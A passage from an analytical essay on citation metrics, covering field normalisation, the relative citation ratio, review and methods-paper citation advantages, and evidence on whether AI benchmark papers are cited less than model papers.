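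Two earlier analyses found that clinical papers had more citations than basic ones. Van Eck and colleagues reproduced both results but concluded that the journals used were not typical of cardiovascular research. Their own maps cover far more papers but do not separate clinical from basic work, so they give no exact figure for the difference in citations. The maps also cannot show why surgical papers have fewer citations. Surgical papers may be just as influential but receive fewer references from surgeons, or they may influence less later research.

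### Weighting each citation by the citing paper's references

An alternative is to adjust the citations themselves, which avoids having to assign the cited paper to a field. Each citation counts as 1/r, where r is the number of references in the citing paper. Ten citations from papers with 20 references each add up to 0.5, while ten from papers with 50 references each add up to 0.2. Zitt and Cointet (2013), in *Citation impacts revisited*, describe normalisation in general as weighting the links in the citation network, which this method does directly.

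In a closed field where every paper gives r references, the mean lifetime count was r ∫ p(a) exp(ga) da. Weighting each citation by 1/r leaves

mean weighted citations = ∫ p(a) exp(ga) da.

The mean weighted count no longer depends on the length of reference lists, and it is 1 in any field that is not growing. Growth still affects the mean, which would be 2.5 in the earlier example of research on large language models.

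Gaps in the database also affect how much each citation counts. For example, a history paper might have 80 references, of which the database contains only five. Each of those five works gets 1/80 of a citation if the weight is based on all the paper's references, or 1/5 if it is based only on those in the database. Using 1/5 corrects for the missing works but gives great weight to a few references that may not be typical.

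The philosopher of science Lisciandra (2025), in *Citation Metrics*, describes the evidence on whether this method outperforms comparisons within fields as mixed.

### The relative citation ratio

Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, built a separate field for each paper. They work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Their ratio is

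relative citation ratio = article citation rate / expected citation rate.

A paper's article citation rate is its citation count divided by the number of years since publication, excluding the calendar year in which it appeared. Its field consists of every paper "co-cited" with it, meaning every paper that appears alongside it in a later reference list. The field citation rate is the average citation rate of the journals that published those co-cited papers.

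Hutchins and colleagues calculate the expected rate from papers funded by the NIH's standard research grant. For each publication year, they fit a straight line that predicts a paper's citation rate from its field citation rate. Suppose a paper from 2019 had 40 citations by the end of 2023, or 10 a year, and its field citation rate is 6. If the line for 2019 is 1 + 0.7 × field citation rate, the expected rate is 5.2 and the ratio of actual to expected is about 1.9. The paper has nearly twice as many citations a year as expected for an NIH-funded paper in a comparable field.

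Co-citation has the advantage of a comparison group that grows quickly, by an average of about 18 papers with each new citation. It also seems to capture a paper's subject well. Hutchins and colleagues compared the titles and abstracts of 1,397 articles with those of other papers and found that the articles shared more characteristic words with co-cited papers than with papers from the same journal.

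Field citation rates also varied much less when they were calculated from co-cited papers (variance 3.4) than from the impact factor of the paper's own journal (variance 33.7). This is weaker evidence, because a single average for all of science would have zero variance but wouldn't adjust for field.

In three sets of expert evaluations, each covering 290 to 2,193 papers, papers with better reviews tended to have higher ratios. Hutchins and colleagues also cite an outside comparison in which their ratio agreed with experts better than mean-based scores and percentiles did, but slightly less well than a score based on weighted citations.

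Hutchins and colleagues were concerned that normalisation might give undeservedly high scores to papers in fields with few citations. Among 544 NIH-funded papers in journal categories with very low citation averages, 53% scored above the overall median when the researchers divided by the category average, but only 38% did on the researchers' own ratio. They see the lower figure as a point in their ratio's favour, but it is one only if these papers really were less influential in their fields than other NIH-funded papers were in theirs. If they were equally influential, about half should be above the median, and 53% is closer to that than 38% is. Establishing how influential they were would take evidence from outside both scores.

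### Critics of the ratio and the reply

In *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017) objected to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. They expected the article citation rate, like any count divided by age, to fall as a paper ages. For new papers, the rate depends too much on the exact date. Dividing by one year instead of two doubles the ratio, and a one-year difference still changes it by 20% after five years.

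Janssens and colleagues' main objection to using co-cited papers was that many of them have little to do with the paper's subject. In their data, an average of 80% of the papers in a co-citation network had been cited alongside the paper in question only once, and two of them had found in earlier work that most such papers were on other topics. They also noted that the journal citation rates were essentially two-year impact factors, which may be too high a standard for older papers. They doubted that journal rates are a good stand-in for a field's citation rate because the fitted lines had slopes of only 0.50 to 0.78.

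In *Additional support for RCR*, Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017) replied with data on NIH-funded papers from 1991. The papers' relative citation ratios (RCRs) were very stable from 1992 to 2014, and those that changed significantly usually rose. In preliminary tests, leaving out papers that had been co-cited only once greatly reduced the number of papers in each field but changed field citation rates by no more than 5%. Their website now marks ratios for papers from the last 18 months as provisional and leaves out papers with fewer than five citations.

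The test of papers co-cited only once is a good answer to the main objection, because stray papers do little harm if they barely change the average. The fitted lines also answer part of the objection about older papers. Each publication year has its own line, which corrects a standard that is too high for all of that year's papers. But the lines cannot correct for differences between fields in how fast citations arrive. For instance, mathematics journals have low two-year citation rates, so an older mathematics paper may have an expected rate that is too low and a ratio that is too high.

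The ratio is also less meaningful outside medicine because its standard is NIH-funded papers. A machine-learning paper with a ratio of 1 would be cited as often as medical papers whose co-cited journals have similar citation rates, but there is no particular reason to expect the two kinds of paper to be cited equally often.

### Comparing with co-cited papers year by year

Ke, Gates and Barabási also use co-cited papers, but they compare citations separately in each year and do without journal rates and the NIH standard. For year t, the score is

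normalised citations in year t = c(t) / mean of c(t) for the papers co-cited with it in year t.

A paper's total score is the sum of its yearly scores, usually over the first ten years. For example, suppose a paper has three citations in one year, and the papers co-cited with it have one, two and two. The co-cited papers' mean is 5/3, so the paper's score for that year is 3 divided by 5/3, or 1.8. Citation inflation has little effect on the score because both counts come from the same year's reference lists.

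Ke and colleagues illustrate the method with two Nature papers from 1985. After ten years, a paper on calcium in muscle cells had 449 citations and one on the Earth's lower mantle had 181. Conventional normalisation keeps the calcium paper well ahead, with a score of 20.5 against 8.3, because both appeared in the same journal and so have the same field label. The network method compares the calcium paper mainly with much-cited work in cell biology and the mantle paper with geoscience. This reverses the order, and the mantle paper scores 30.7 against 14.1 for the calcium paper.

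Ke and colleagues tested the new score on 87 papers that *Physical Review Letters* had named as milestones. These generally ranked higher among the journal's papers on the new score than on raw counts. The score also brought more fields into the top 5% of all papers, and mathematics' share of those papers rose from 0.19% to 1.6%.

However, conventional scores that adjust for field and year balanced the fields about as well as the network method, and slightly better at some cutoffs. The network method is therefore mainly useful for papers whose journals don't clearly indicate their subject, such as those in Nature. It may also help with machine learning, where many papers appear at conferences and journal categories do not apply. But Ke and colleagues studied only journal literature, and they warn that articles may not be the main form of publication in computer science.

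Comparing a paper with its co-cited papers sets a standard higher than the field's true average, because papers that nobody cites in a given year are left out and highly cited papers are more likely than others to be cited alongside any given paper. A paper that scores 1 for the year can therefore have done better than most in its field.

Using the mean also brings back the problem in the ten-paper example. Suppose that a machine-learning paper is co-cited with 500 others that average 20 citations that year. If another paper cites both this paper and the ResNet paper, which had about 20,000 citations or more from papers published in 2023, the mean rises from 20 to about 60. That one reference to ResNet cuts the machine-learning paper's score for the year by about two thirds. Medians or logarithms would reduce this effect, but would also shrink the lead of the top papers.

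### Can a division into fields be neutral?

Lisciandra argues that citation metrics fail to "carve science at its joints". The categories that database companies define are too broad. General economics, for example, includes both macroeconomics and the history of economic thought, and nobody should expect the two to have similar citation rates. Software can instead group papers by their references and keywords, but it can also put papers in the wrong group.

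Lisciandra links this to Thomas Kuhn's view that scientific revolutions grow out of "normal science", the patient work of solving problems within an accepted framework. If funders judge a small field by the citation rates of a larger one, they may withdraw support from good normal science before it can lead anywhere. The evidence from medicine supports the first step of this argument, since surgical research can look worse than it would if compared with other surgical research. Lisciandra offers no data on whether funders have withdrawn support from any field for this reason.

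Lisciandra claims only that more than two decades of work have not produced a satisfactory classification, not that one is impossible. But there is reason to suspect that no classification could suit every purpose. Comparing a neurosurgery paper with other neurosurgery papers shows whether it did well for its area, but a funder choosing between areas might also want to know how much attention the area receives, which a comparison with all of clinical neurology takes into account.

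Comparing papers within narrower fields removes more of the differences in citation habits, but it can also remove differences in impact. A paper that founds a popular topic raises the citation counts of the papers that follow it, so comparing it only with papers on that topic hides part of its impact. If each paper were the only one in its field, every paper with at least one citation would score exactly 1.

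## Are overviews and methods papers cited more than other papers?

Papers in the same narrow field can summarise earlier work, introduce a method or report a new result. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) sums up the common view that surveys, textbooks, tools, benchmarks and datasets get many citations. The evidence for surveys is strong, but much of the evidence for methods and tools comes from a few extremely successful papers, which are a poor guide to typical ones.

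### The advantage of reviews

*Overcitation and overrepresentation of review papers in the most cited papers* (Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero, 2018) compared reviews with original research articles in the 35 largest subject areas of the Web of Science's science index. On average, reviews had 2.95 times as many citations as articles. The ratio was about 1.6 in oncology and 2 in biochemistry, and the highest in any area was more than 6. About 5% of reviews had no citations, compared with 10% of articles.

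Reviews are even more prominent among the most-cited papers, as these figures for 2000 to 2015 show:

| Subject area | Reviews among all publications | Reviews in the top 1% | Reviews in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 10.9% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| Neuroscience | 6.1% | 32.7% | 53.1% |
| Surgery | 3.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| Electrical engineering | 0.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Mathematics | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
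| Average of 35 areas | 4.3% | 21.8% | 33.8% |

Reviews tend to have a larger citation advantage in fields where they are rare. In electrical engineering, reviews are about 11 times as common among the top 1% most cited publications as among all publications, compared with about 5 times in pharmacology. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero suggest that some areas may have too many reviews or that others may have too few, and their data fit both explanations.

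The advantage of reviews also grows with time. For papers from 2000, the ratio of reviews' citations to articles' citations rose from 2.2 after one year to 3.1 after 15 years, because citations to articles peak sooner and then decline faster. Counting citations over a short period therefore understates reviews' eventual advantage.

These differences can affect careers. One Spanish programme for centres of excellence required the director and at least ten other researchers to have more than 1.5 times the world average number of citations for their area. If that average is close to the average for articles, a researcher whose articles and reviews each get the usual number of citations for their type would meet this threshold once about 26% of those papers were reviews. In a survey that Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero cite, Norwegian researchers felt that citation counts overstated the value of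 their reviews.

### One review in place of many originals

Good reviews have high citation counts partly because they help people who are new to a subject, and partly because citing a review takes less work than reading and judging the original studies. An author who would otherwise have cited five studies may cite one review of them instead, so the review gains a citation and each study loses one.

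Suppose a review covers 100 papers, and without the review, 50 new papers a year would each cite four of them, for a total of 200 citations. If half of the new papers cite only the review, it gets 25 citations a year. The 100 originals share the remaining 100 citations, averaging one a year instead of two. The review is then cited 25 times as often as the average paper it covers, even though the topic as a whole gets fewer citations.

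Social Science Space's *Does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations* (2021) describes an analysis of articles that *Annual Review* journals cited between 1990 and 2016. After being included in a single review, the median article received 38% fewer citations over the rest of its lifetime than it otherwise would have. Almost 70% of the articles lost citations.

The estimated loss of citations depends on a prediction of how often the papers would have been cited without the review. Reviews may tend to cover papers when interest in them is near its peak, and citations to such papers would soon have fallen anyway. Unless the prediction fully allows for this, the estimated loss will include some of that decline.

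Comparing reviews only with other reviews removes their advantage, but original papers still lose citations to reviews. An article on a topic with a popular review can therefore have a lower normalised score than an equally influential article on a topic that nobody has reviewed.

### Methods and software among the most-cited papers

In 2014, Nature ranked the 100 most-cited papers in the Web of Science, which then held about 58 million items. Three papers had more than 100,000 citations, and INSEAD's *Top 100 most cited papers* (2014) notes that all three were in biology and were published before 1980. The summary in AcaWiki's *The top 100 papers* says that most of the papers on the list introduced methods that had become standard, though a few reported famous discoveries.

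In mloss' *A third of the top 100 papers are about software* (2014), a blogger counted 21 papers on the list about software and 12 more about methods or statistics that people later turned into software. One of the 21 describes a program that aligns genetic sequences, and another describes a program that checks protein structures.

Researchers may stop citing an important discovery once it is in the textbooks, but they often go on citing the paper that introduced a method they use. The database company Clarivate explains in *Essential Science Indicators* that citations to discoveries can rise quickly and then fall, while citations to methods can grow for several years as more researchers adopt them. Like reviews, methods papers can therefore be at a disadvantage when citations are counted over a short period.

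Machine learning had little place in the 2014 ranking. The mloss post pointed out that all the citations to papers in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* over five years, added together, would not reach the top 100. Eleven years later, Nature ranked the 25 most-cited papers of this century, and about a third were on AI. The blog post *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025) lists nine AI papers, but one describes lme4, a package for fitting a conventional type of statistical model.

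Five of the other eight are best known for introducing a method or network design: ResNet, the transformer, random forests (which combine many decision trees), and the image-processing networks AlexNet and U-Net. The remaining three are a paper on the software library scikit-learn, one on the ImageNet collection of labelled images, and a 2015 overview called "Deep Learning". The University of Toronto reports that the transformer paper ranked seventh, AlexNet eighth and the overview sixteenth. It also mentions a paper on the list from outside AI, which gives guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. AI has also become prominent in other fields, including among the neuroscience papers in The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025).

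These rankings are weak evidence about ordinary methods papers. The 2014 list includes about one in every 580,000 items in the database. If a few methods are used everywhere and most are never used, methods papers can fill the top of a ranking even if the typical one gets fewer citations than the typical empirical paper.

### How authors cite methods

*Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (Small, 2018) classified a larger sample, the 1,000 most-cited biomedical papers, by how later authors referred to them. It found that 55% were methods papers. *Exploring Scientific Contributions through Citation Context and Division of Labor* (2024) found that most papers contribute mainly empirical results and that fewer contribute theories or methods. Together, these results suggest that methods papers are over-represented among highly cited papers, although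 the two analyses used different collections and categories.

*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) describes Small's analysis of 646,347 citing sentences, which found that methods papers were also cited in different words from other papers. The word "using" appeared in about 43% of the sentences that cited a methods paper and 6% of those that cited another kind of paper. Sentences citing the other papers were more likely to contain "may", "suggest" or "show". The frequency of "using" alone was enough to classify 89.5% of the papers correctly, compared with 55% if every paper had been called a methods paper.

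A citation with "using" is fairly good evidence that the author did something with the cited work. This matters because authors surveyed by Teplitskiy and colleagues reported that most of their citations reflected a minor influence at most. But a work can be widely used and still have little influence on the results. If three programs align genetic sequences equally well, researchers who use the most popular one will cite it thousands of times, even though either of the others would have given them much the same results.

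### Long papers, short papers and shared tasks

In *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature*, Mohammad (2020) matched papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, with citation counts from the Google Scholar profiles of authors who had at least three papers in the archive. This left out about a quarter of the archive's papers, probably including many by people who published little in the field. The 26,949 matched papers from 1965 to 2016 had a mean of 45 citations and a median of 12 as of June 2019.

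Mohammad compared publication formats, which are only a rough guide to the type of contribution. Journal papers had a mean of 204 citations and a median of 55, far more than any other format, though their lead over papers at the top conferences was much smaller for 2010 to 2016. At ACL, the field's leading conference, long papers from 2003 to 2016 had almost three times as many citations as short ones on average. Their median was two and a half times as high, so a few highly cited long papers cannot explain most of the gap. Authors are likely to choose the short format for smaller contributions, so length itself may not be the cause.

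The results for shared tasks are more relevant to benchmarks. A shared task is a competition in which organisers provide data and a test, and teams enter systems. The organisers write a paper describing the task, and the teams write papers describing their systems. Shared-task papers from 2010 to 2016 had mean citation counts at least as high as those of papers from two well-regarded conferences, COLING and EACL, but lower medians.

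The high means came largely from papers describing the tasks and from some of the winning teams' papers, while most other teams' papers had far fewer citations. In *The State of NLP Literature*, Mohammad (2019) adds that task descriptions dominate the list of the most-cited shared-task papers. About half of all shared-task papers had at least ten citations, compared with 70% to 80% of papers in journals and at the top conferences.

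Software papers show a similar pattern. A 2014 demonstration paper for Stanford CoreNLP, a set of language-processing tools, had 3,543 citations and was among the most-cited NLP papers of its decade, but only 43% of demonstration papers had ten or more citations. Papers with "automatic evaluation" in the title averaged 337 citations, with a median of 24. A paper on a new tool or evaluation metric will usually get fewer citations than the average for its type.

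### Does interpretability research influence NLP?

Interpretability research tries to explain the predictions or inner workings of AI models. Critics say it has little effect on how people build those models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested this criticism for interpretability and other analysis of model behavior together. They collected 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, of whom 61% did not work on interpretability or analysis.

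The citation success index is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another, which keeps a few famous papers from dominating the comparison. By this measure, interpretability and analysis papers from 2023 had more citations than machine translation papers 57.1% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

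An index of 57.1% implies a modest lead. If citation counts in both groups follow the lognormal distribution described earlier, with σ² = 1.3, the typical interpretability and analysis paper has about a third more citations than the typical translation paper. Under the same assumption, the threefold advantage of reviews would give an index of about 75%.

Authors cited the most influential interpretability and analysis papers mainly as background, but cited the most popular papers on other subjects mainly for their methods. Many of the latter introduced well-known models, datasets or techniques. Two papers with equal citation counts can therefore have had different kinds of effect.

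In the survey, 60% of respondents from outside the subfield said its research had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Background citations may reflect this kind of influence. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. People who volunteered for the survey may be unusually interested in the subject, although respondents who worked in the subfield rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

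The critics are partly right about the best-known papers. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability or analysis work, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic labels. However, over a third of the papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on its ten most-cited papers proposed new methods. The subfield does lead in citations, and its work has influenced some new methods, but it does not seem to have driven the most popular models and datasets.

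### Citations to data papers

A data paper describes a dataset so that others can find and reuse it. Li, Huang and Jeng (2025), in *Are data papers cited as research data?*, found that very few citations of data papers reflect reuse, which makes citation counts a poor measure of it. They chose 50 papers with at least ten citations each from *Data in Brief*, a journal that publishes only data papers, and examined 437 sentences citing them in 309 research articles.

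Only 11% of the sentences citing the 50 data papers concerned the data, and only 6.2% described using the data. Research findings, which data papers are not supposed to contain, were the subject of 47%, and research methods of 30%. For 34 of the papers, no citing sentence concerned the data, and for only four papers did more than half.

The sample is small and comes from a single journal, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. They probably do not hold for popular machine-learning datasets, which researchers often cite when they report a system's score. Still, the result is a reason not to treat citations to a dataset as a count of its users. A data paper might have 100 citations but only a handful from papers that used its data.

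### Why databases cannot correct for these differences

The Web of Science has 39 document types, including "article", "review" and "letter", but none of the common ones separates methods papers from papers that report an experiment or a dataset. Normalised scores that adjust for document type therefore don't remove most of the differences in citations between types of contribution.

Suppose that a tenth of a field's articles introduce methods and average 60 citations, while the rest average 20. The field's mean is then 24. Dividing by this mean gives the average methods paper a score of 2.5 and the average other paper a score of 0.83, so the threefold gap remains.

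Whether a paper is labelled a "review" depends on the database's rules. Until February 2010, the Web of Science counted any paper with more than 100 references as a review. It now relies mainly on the journal section a paper appears in and on whether the word "review" appears in prominent places, so it may label an overview described as a survey as an ordinary article. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero cite a check in which 87% of the papers that the Web of Science labelled as reviews were reviews, compared with 82% in Scopus. These figures do not include reviews that the databases had labelled as something else.

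### Coding contributions by title, by hand or by language model

Researchers who want finer categories have to create them, and the easiest way is to search titles for keywords. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *QUITOBENCH* to estimate how many papers introduce benchmarks or datasets. They counted papers whose titles contained terms such as "benchmark", "dataset for" or "introducing", and arrived at 9.9% in NLP, 6.8% in computer vision and 4.2% in time series research.

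They expected most of the papers found this way to be genuine but did not measure an error rate. One of their two examples of a suitable title, "ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database", contains none of their keywords, so the search would miss it. The search would also wrongly count a paper titled "Introducing" followed by the name of a new model as a benchmark paper.

Reading abstracts gives better information, but people disagree about how to classify them. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences from the abstracts of 1,902 papers on African languages into eight kinds of contribution, such as a new dataset, a new method or new knowledge about a language. On a sample of 500 papers, the agreement score between human annotators was 0.72. It was almost as high between annotators and two inexpensive language models, at 0.71 and 0.67.

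Some kinds of contribution are much easier to recognise than others. Belay and colleagues also tested automatic classifiers using the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every case and makes no false identifications. The language model they tested scored 0.80 for new datasets and 0.76 for new methods, but only 0.47 for new tasks. Classifiers trained on labelled examples scored up to 0.85 for methods. An abstract can contain several kinds of contribution, so forcing each paper into one category would lose information.

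Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to assign papers to conference tracks. Its F1 score was only 0.61 across all tracks, though it identified interpretability and analysis papers with 78% and 88% accuracy on two other test sets. They also repeated their analysis using only papers whose track they knew from the conferences.

Small classifies papers by how later authors cite them, which shows what readers took from each paper. But this method cannot classify a paper that nobody has cited, and it provides little evidence about a paper with only a few citations. It therefore works much better for studying the most-cited papers than for comparing the average citation counts of different types, because those averages must include papers with few or no citations.

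Labelling errors usually make the types of paper look more alike in citations than they are. Suppose that methods papers average 60 citations and an equal number of other papers average 20. If a random 20% of each group gets the wrong label, the averages become 52 and 28, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9. Errors that are not random can distort the comparison in either direction. For example, if a title search finds obscure dataset papers with "dataset for" in their titles but misses the ImageNet paper, dataset papers will look less cited than they are.

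## Are benchmark papers cited less than papers that release models?

A benchmark paper offers a test, often with a dataset, for scoring AI systems. A model paper describes a trained model, which its authors usually release. The belief that model papers get more citations is common enough to appear in a language model's output. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reproduces a language model's prediction of which of two papers had more citations. One presented OpenCIL, a benchmark for image classifiers that keep learning new categories, and the other was an overview of YOLOv11, a popular model for finding objects in images. The prediction favoured the overview, on the grounds that overviews of major models are "typically cited more than specialized benchmarks". The answer included no citation counts, and the overview might get more citations simply because it is an overview.

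No published study seems to have compared benchmark papers with model papers from the same year and subfield, so the belief that benchmark papers are cited less remains untested. The closest studies compare benchmark or dataset papers with all other papers on similar subjects.

### Benchmarks and datasets against other papers

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark papers with other papers on three safety problems of large language models. (This is a different Chu from the one who wrote with Evans.) The problems were prompt injection, in which planted text misleads a model; jailbreaks, which get around its safeguards; and hallucination, in which it produces false content. The team found 31 benchmark papers from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They took the 382 other papers, which exclude surveys, from four reading lists that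 researchers maintain online. Few of these are likely to be papers that release models, since research on the three problems is not mainly about building new ones.

The benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations, excluding self-citations, and the other papers averaged 47.8. But when Chu and colleagues compared ranks instead of means, they found no significant difference. Their effect size implies that a random benchmark paper had more citations than a random other paper 56.5% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 47% to 66%). If counts follow the lognormal distribution described earlier, with σ² = 1.3, the typical benchmark paper had about 30% more citations than the typical other paper, with an interval from 13% fewer to 94% more.

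Chu and colleagues conclude that any real difference is small, because their test had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. This is a good reason to doubt that benchmark papers have a large disadvantage, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have an advantage, since the interval includes the possibility that a typical benchmark paper gets nearly twice as many citations as a typical paper that releases a model.

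A few highly cited papers could explain the gap between the means. The gap amounts to about 6,600 citations over the 382 other papers, so six or seven papers with 1,000 citations each would account for it. Chu and colleagues also asked 42 researchers which kind of work had more influence. Seventeen chose benchmarks, 21 chose other work and four were unsure. Three of those four said that other work has a "higher upper bound but also a very low lower bound", which fits the citation data.

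Age explains part of the gap in means. Benchmark papers had 36% fewer citations on average but only 17% fewer per day since release, which suggests that they were newer. The mix of topics also differed, with 42% of the benchmark papers covering hallucination, compared with 27% of the others. Benchmarks did worst on this topic, with averages below 60% of the other papers' on most measures. On prompt injection, the two groups had almost the same average citation count. Chu and colleagues pooled the topics because they had only 6 to 13 benchmarks on each, so their main test does not fully match papers by subject.

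The way they chose the papers probably biased the comparison against benchmarks, if it had any effect. They searched for every benchmark that met their criteria, but included other papers only if someone had put them on a reading list. The average paper on jailbreaks would probably have fewer citations than one on such a list.

Datasets did less well in a comparison from software engineering. In *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021) examined papers from a conference on mining software repositories, the archives where programmers keep code and its history. The conference has had a track for data papers, which describe datasets, since 2013. For each year, the team randomly selected as many other papers as there were data papers and looked up both groups in Scopus. The 78 data papers had a median of 5 citations, compared with 10 for the 78 other papers.

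| Comparison | Benchmark or data papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of language models, mean | 30.6 | 47.8 |
| Prompt injection only, mean | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Software repositories, mean | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Software repositories, median | 5 | 10 |
| Software repositories, highest count | 158 | 107 |

In the software comparison, data papers had a lower mean citation count than the other group, and the medians differed even more in proportion. A few famous papers in the other group therefore do not explain the lower mean. The most-cited paper in the two matched groups was a data paper.

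Because Kotti and colleagues matched papers by year and conference, this is good evidence about those data papers, but it is hard to apply to AI benchmarks. Many of the datasets are collections of raw material, such as records of code changes, rather than tests. The papers were also not matched by length, and long papers may get more citations, as they do at ACL.

### Why a model might attract more citations

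Authors may use a model as a component of their own system, compare their system with it as a baseline, or mention it only as background, and in each case they may cite its paper. If only the people who run a benchmark cite the benchmark's paper, a model paper has more ways to gain citations.

But researchers also cite datasets that they do not use. Kotti and colleagues read the studies that cited 81 data papers and found that 440 of the 1,169 citations, or 38%, came from work that used the data. Most of the rest mentioned a data paper as an example. Models may still get more of these background citations than datasets do.

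A benchmark can also lose its use when it becomes saturated, meaning that the leading systems all score close to the maximum and it no longer distinguishes between them. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compared citations per month for datasets that test whether a system can answer questions about a text. Some older datasets had high totals but low monthly averages because researchers now rarely used them, while SQuAD 2.0 had gained citations quickly despite being newer. Saturation therefore limits the future growth of a benchmark's citation count without reducing the existing total.

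Newer models replace older ones too, and nobody seems to have measured whether benchmark papers or model papers lose citations faster. The software datasets suggest that the rate varies widely within a type. Use of most of them peaked in the second year after publication and fell sharply in the third, but the most-used ones kept or gained users.

Even if authors cite models more often than benchmarks, the average model paper need not have more citations, because the average also depends on how many papers share them. Suppose that the papers in a field each cite an average of b benchmark papers and m model papers, and that the field has published B benchmark papers and M model papers. Then

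mean citations per benchmark paper / mean citations per model paper = (b/m) × (M/B).

If authors cite equal numbers of each, the rarer type has the higher average.

Whether model papers or benchmark papers are rarer depends on the sample. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) classified 100 papers from the 2022 EMNLP conference by contribution and found that 27 offered a new dataset and 7 a new pre-trained model. If the two groups received the same total number of citations, the average model paper would have almost four times as many citations as the average dataset paper. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used public registries that listed 418 models and 248 benchmarks. If each entry had one paper and the two groups again had equal total citations, the average benchmark paper would have 1.7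 times as many citations as the average model paper.

Both pairs of numbers are imperfect. Many new datasets at EMNLP may not be benchmarks, the registries probably leave out obscure benchmarks, and some companies release models without a citable paper. But the choice of pair changes the predicted ratio by a factor of more than six, enough to reverse the answer. Reasoning about how researchers use models and benchmarks therefore cannot settle which type of paper has the higher average citation count.

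Neuromorphic engineering is a small field in which the number of papers limits how often the average dataset is cited. Its researchers build sensors and computers that work somewhat like nervous systems, such as cameras that record only changes in brightness. Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, catalogued 423 of the field's datasets, 386 of which came with an academic paper. Every year since 2015, the number of papers citing at least one dataset has been about 14 times the number of new datasets, and the median citing paper cites just one. If the field stopped growing and every such paper cited exactly one dataset, the average dataset would eventually get about 14 citations, however useful the datasets were. The actual average is higher, mainly because reviews cite many datasets, in one case 92.

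### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the rest

Some of the best-known papers in machine learning introduced datasets that became benchmarks. The ImageNet paper, for example, is on Nature's list of the century's 25 most-cited papers. Researchers have used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, since 2009. *How small is big enough* (2025) reports, based on econometric analysis, that CIFAR-10 had a significant and lasting role in technological progress, and that citation data show its importance for the early scientific literature. The study points to the dataset's small but still useful size as a key factor.

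ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show that benchmarks can attract many citations, but they are weak evidence about the typical benchmark because researchers single them out for their success. For example, if 95 benchmark papers have 10 citations each and five have 1,000 each, the average is 59.5 and the median is 10. Someone who knows only the five famous papers would expect a new benchmark to get about 1,000 citations, when it would probably get about 10.

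Researchers use datasets unevenly. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that machine learning research concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counted the papers that reported results on each dataset in Papers With Code, an online collection of results. The most popular 10% of datasets accounted for half of all use in language research, and the most popular 5% accounted for half in computer vision.

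Use of language datasets is about as concentrated as citations are. Under the same lognormal distribution as before, the top 10% of papers receive 44% of citations, close to the 50% for language datasets. The top 5% of papers receive 31%, so use of computer vision datasets is clearly more concentrated than citations. But the dataset figures pool datasets of all ages. Among datasets that first appeared in the collection in 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision accounted for half of the use. The top 22% of papers in the lognormal distribution receive 64% of citations, so use of the 2018 datasets was more even. One reason may be that the collection leaves out datasets on which no one has reported a result.

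Cohen and Marcireau used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally new citations were distributed among neuromorphic datasets. It is 0 if all datasets receive the same number of new citations and close to 1 if a single dataset receives nearly all of them. For datasets at least a year old, it rose to 0.65 in 2025. The lognormal distribution for ordinary papers has a Gini coefficient of 0.58, so citations are distributed only somewhat more unequally among these datasets. Part of the difference may again come from pooling datasets of different ages.

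If citations follow a lognormal distribution, a Gini coefficient of 0.65 for neuromorphic datasets means that their median is 42% of their average, compared with 52% for ordinary papers. If both groups had the same average, the typical dataset would have about a fifth fewer citations than the typical paper. Concentration can therefore lower the typical benchmark's count relative to other papers, but only modestly at this level.

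Cebrian and colleagues report a much higher Gini coefficient of 0.89 for benchmark "authority", but it does not measure how unequally benchmark papers are cited. They gave each benchmark an authority score of

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars),

where stars are the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to a project. They then divided the score among the institutions of the benchmark's authors. Because of the logarithm, a benchmark with 10,000 citations scores only twice as high as one with 100, if neither has any stars. Most of the inequality probably arises because a few institutions take part in many benchmarks. Cebrian and colleagues collected citations only for benchmarks, so their data cannot show whether citations to models are more or less concentrated.

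### What top lists and conference tracks can show

Whether benchmark papers or model papers lead a list of the most-cited papers depends on how the two types are defined. Besides the ImageNet paper, Nature's list includes the AlexNet and ResNet papers. Both describe trained networks, so they could count as model papers, and models would then lead benchmarks. But later researchers mostly took up the designs and trained their own versions, so the two could also count as method papers. The list would then contain a benchmark and no clear example of a model paper.

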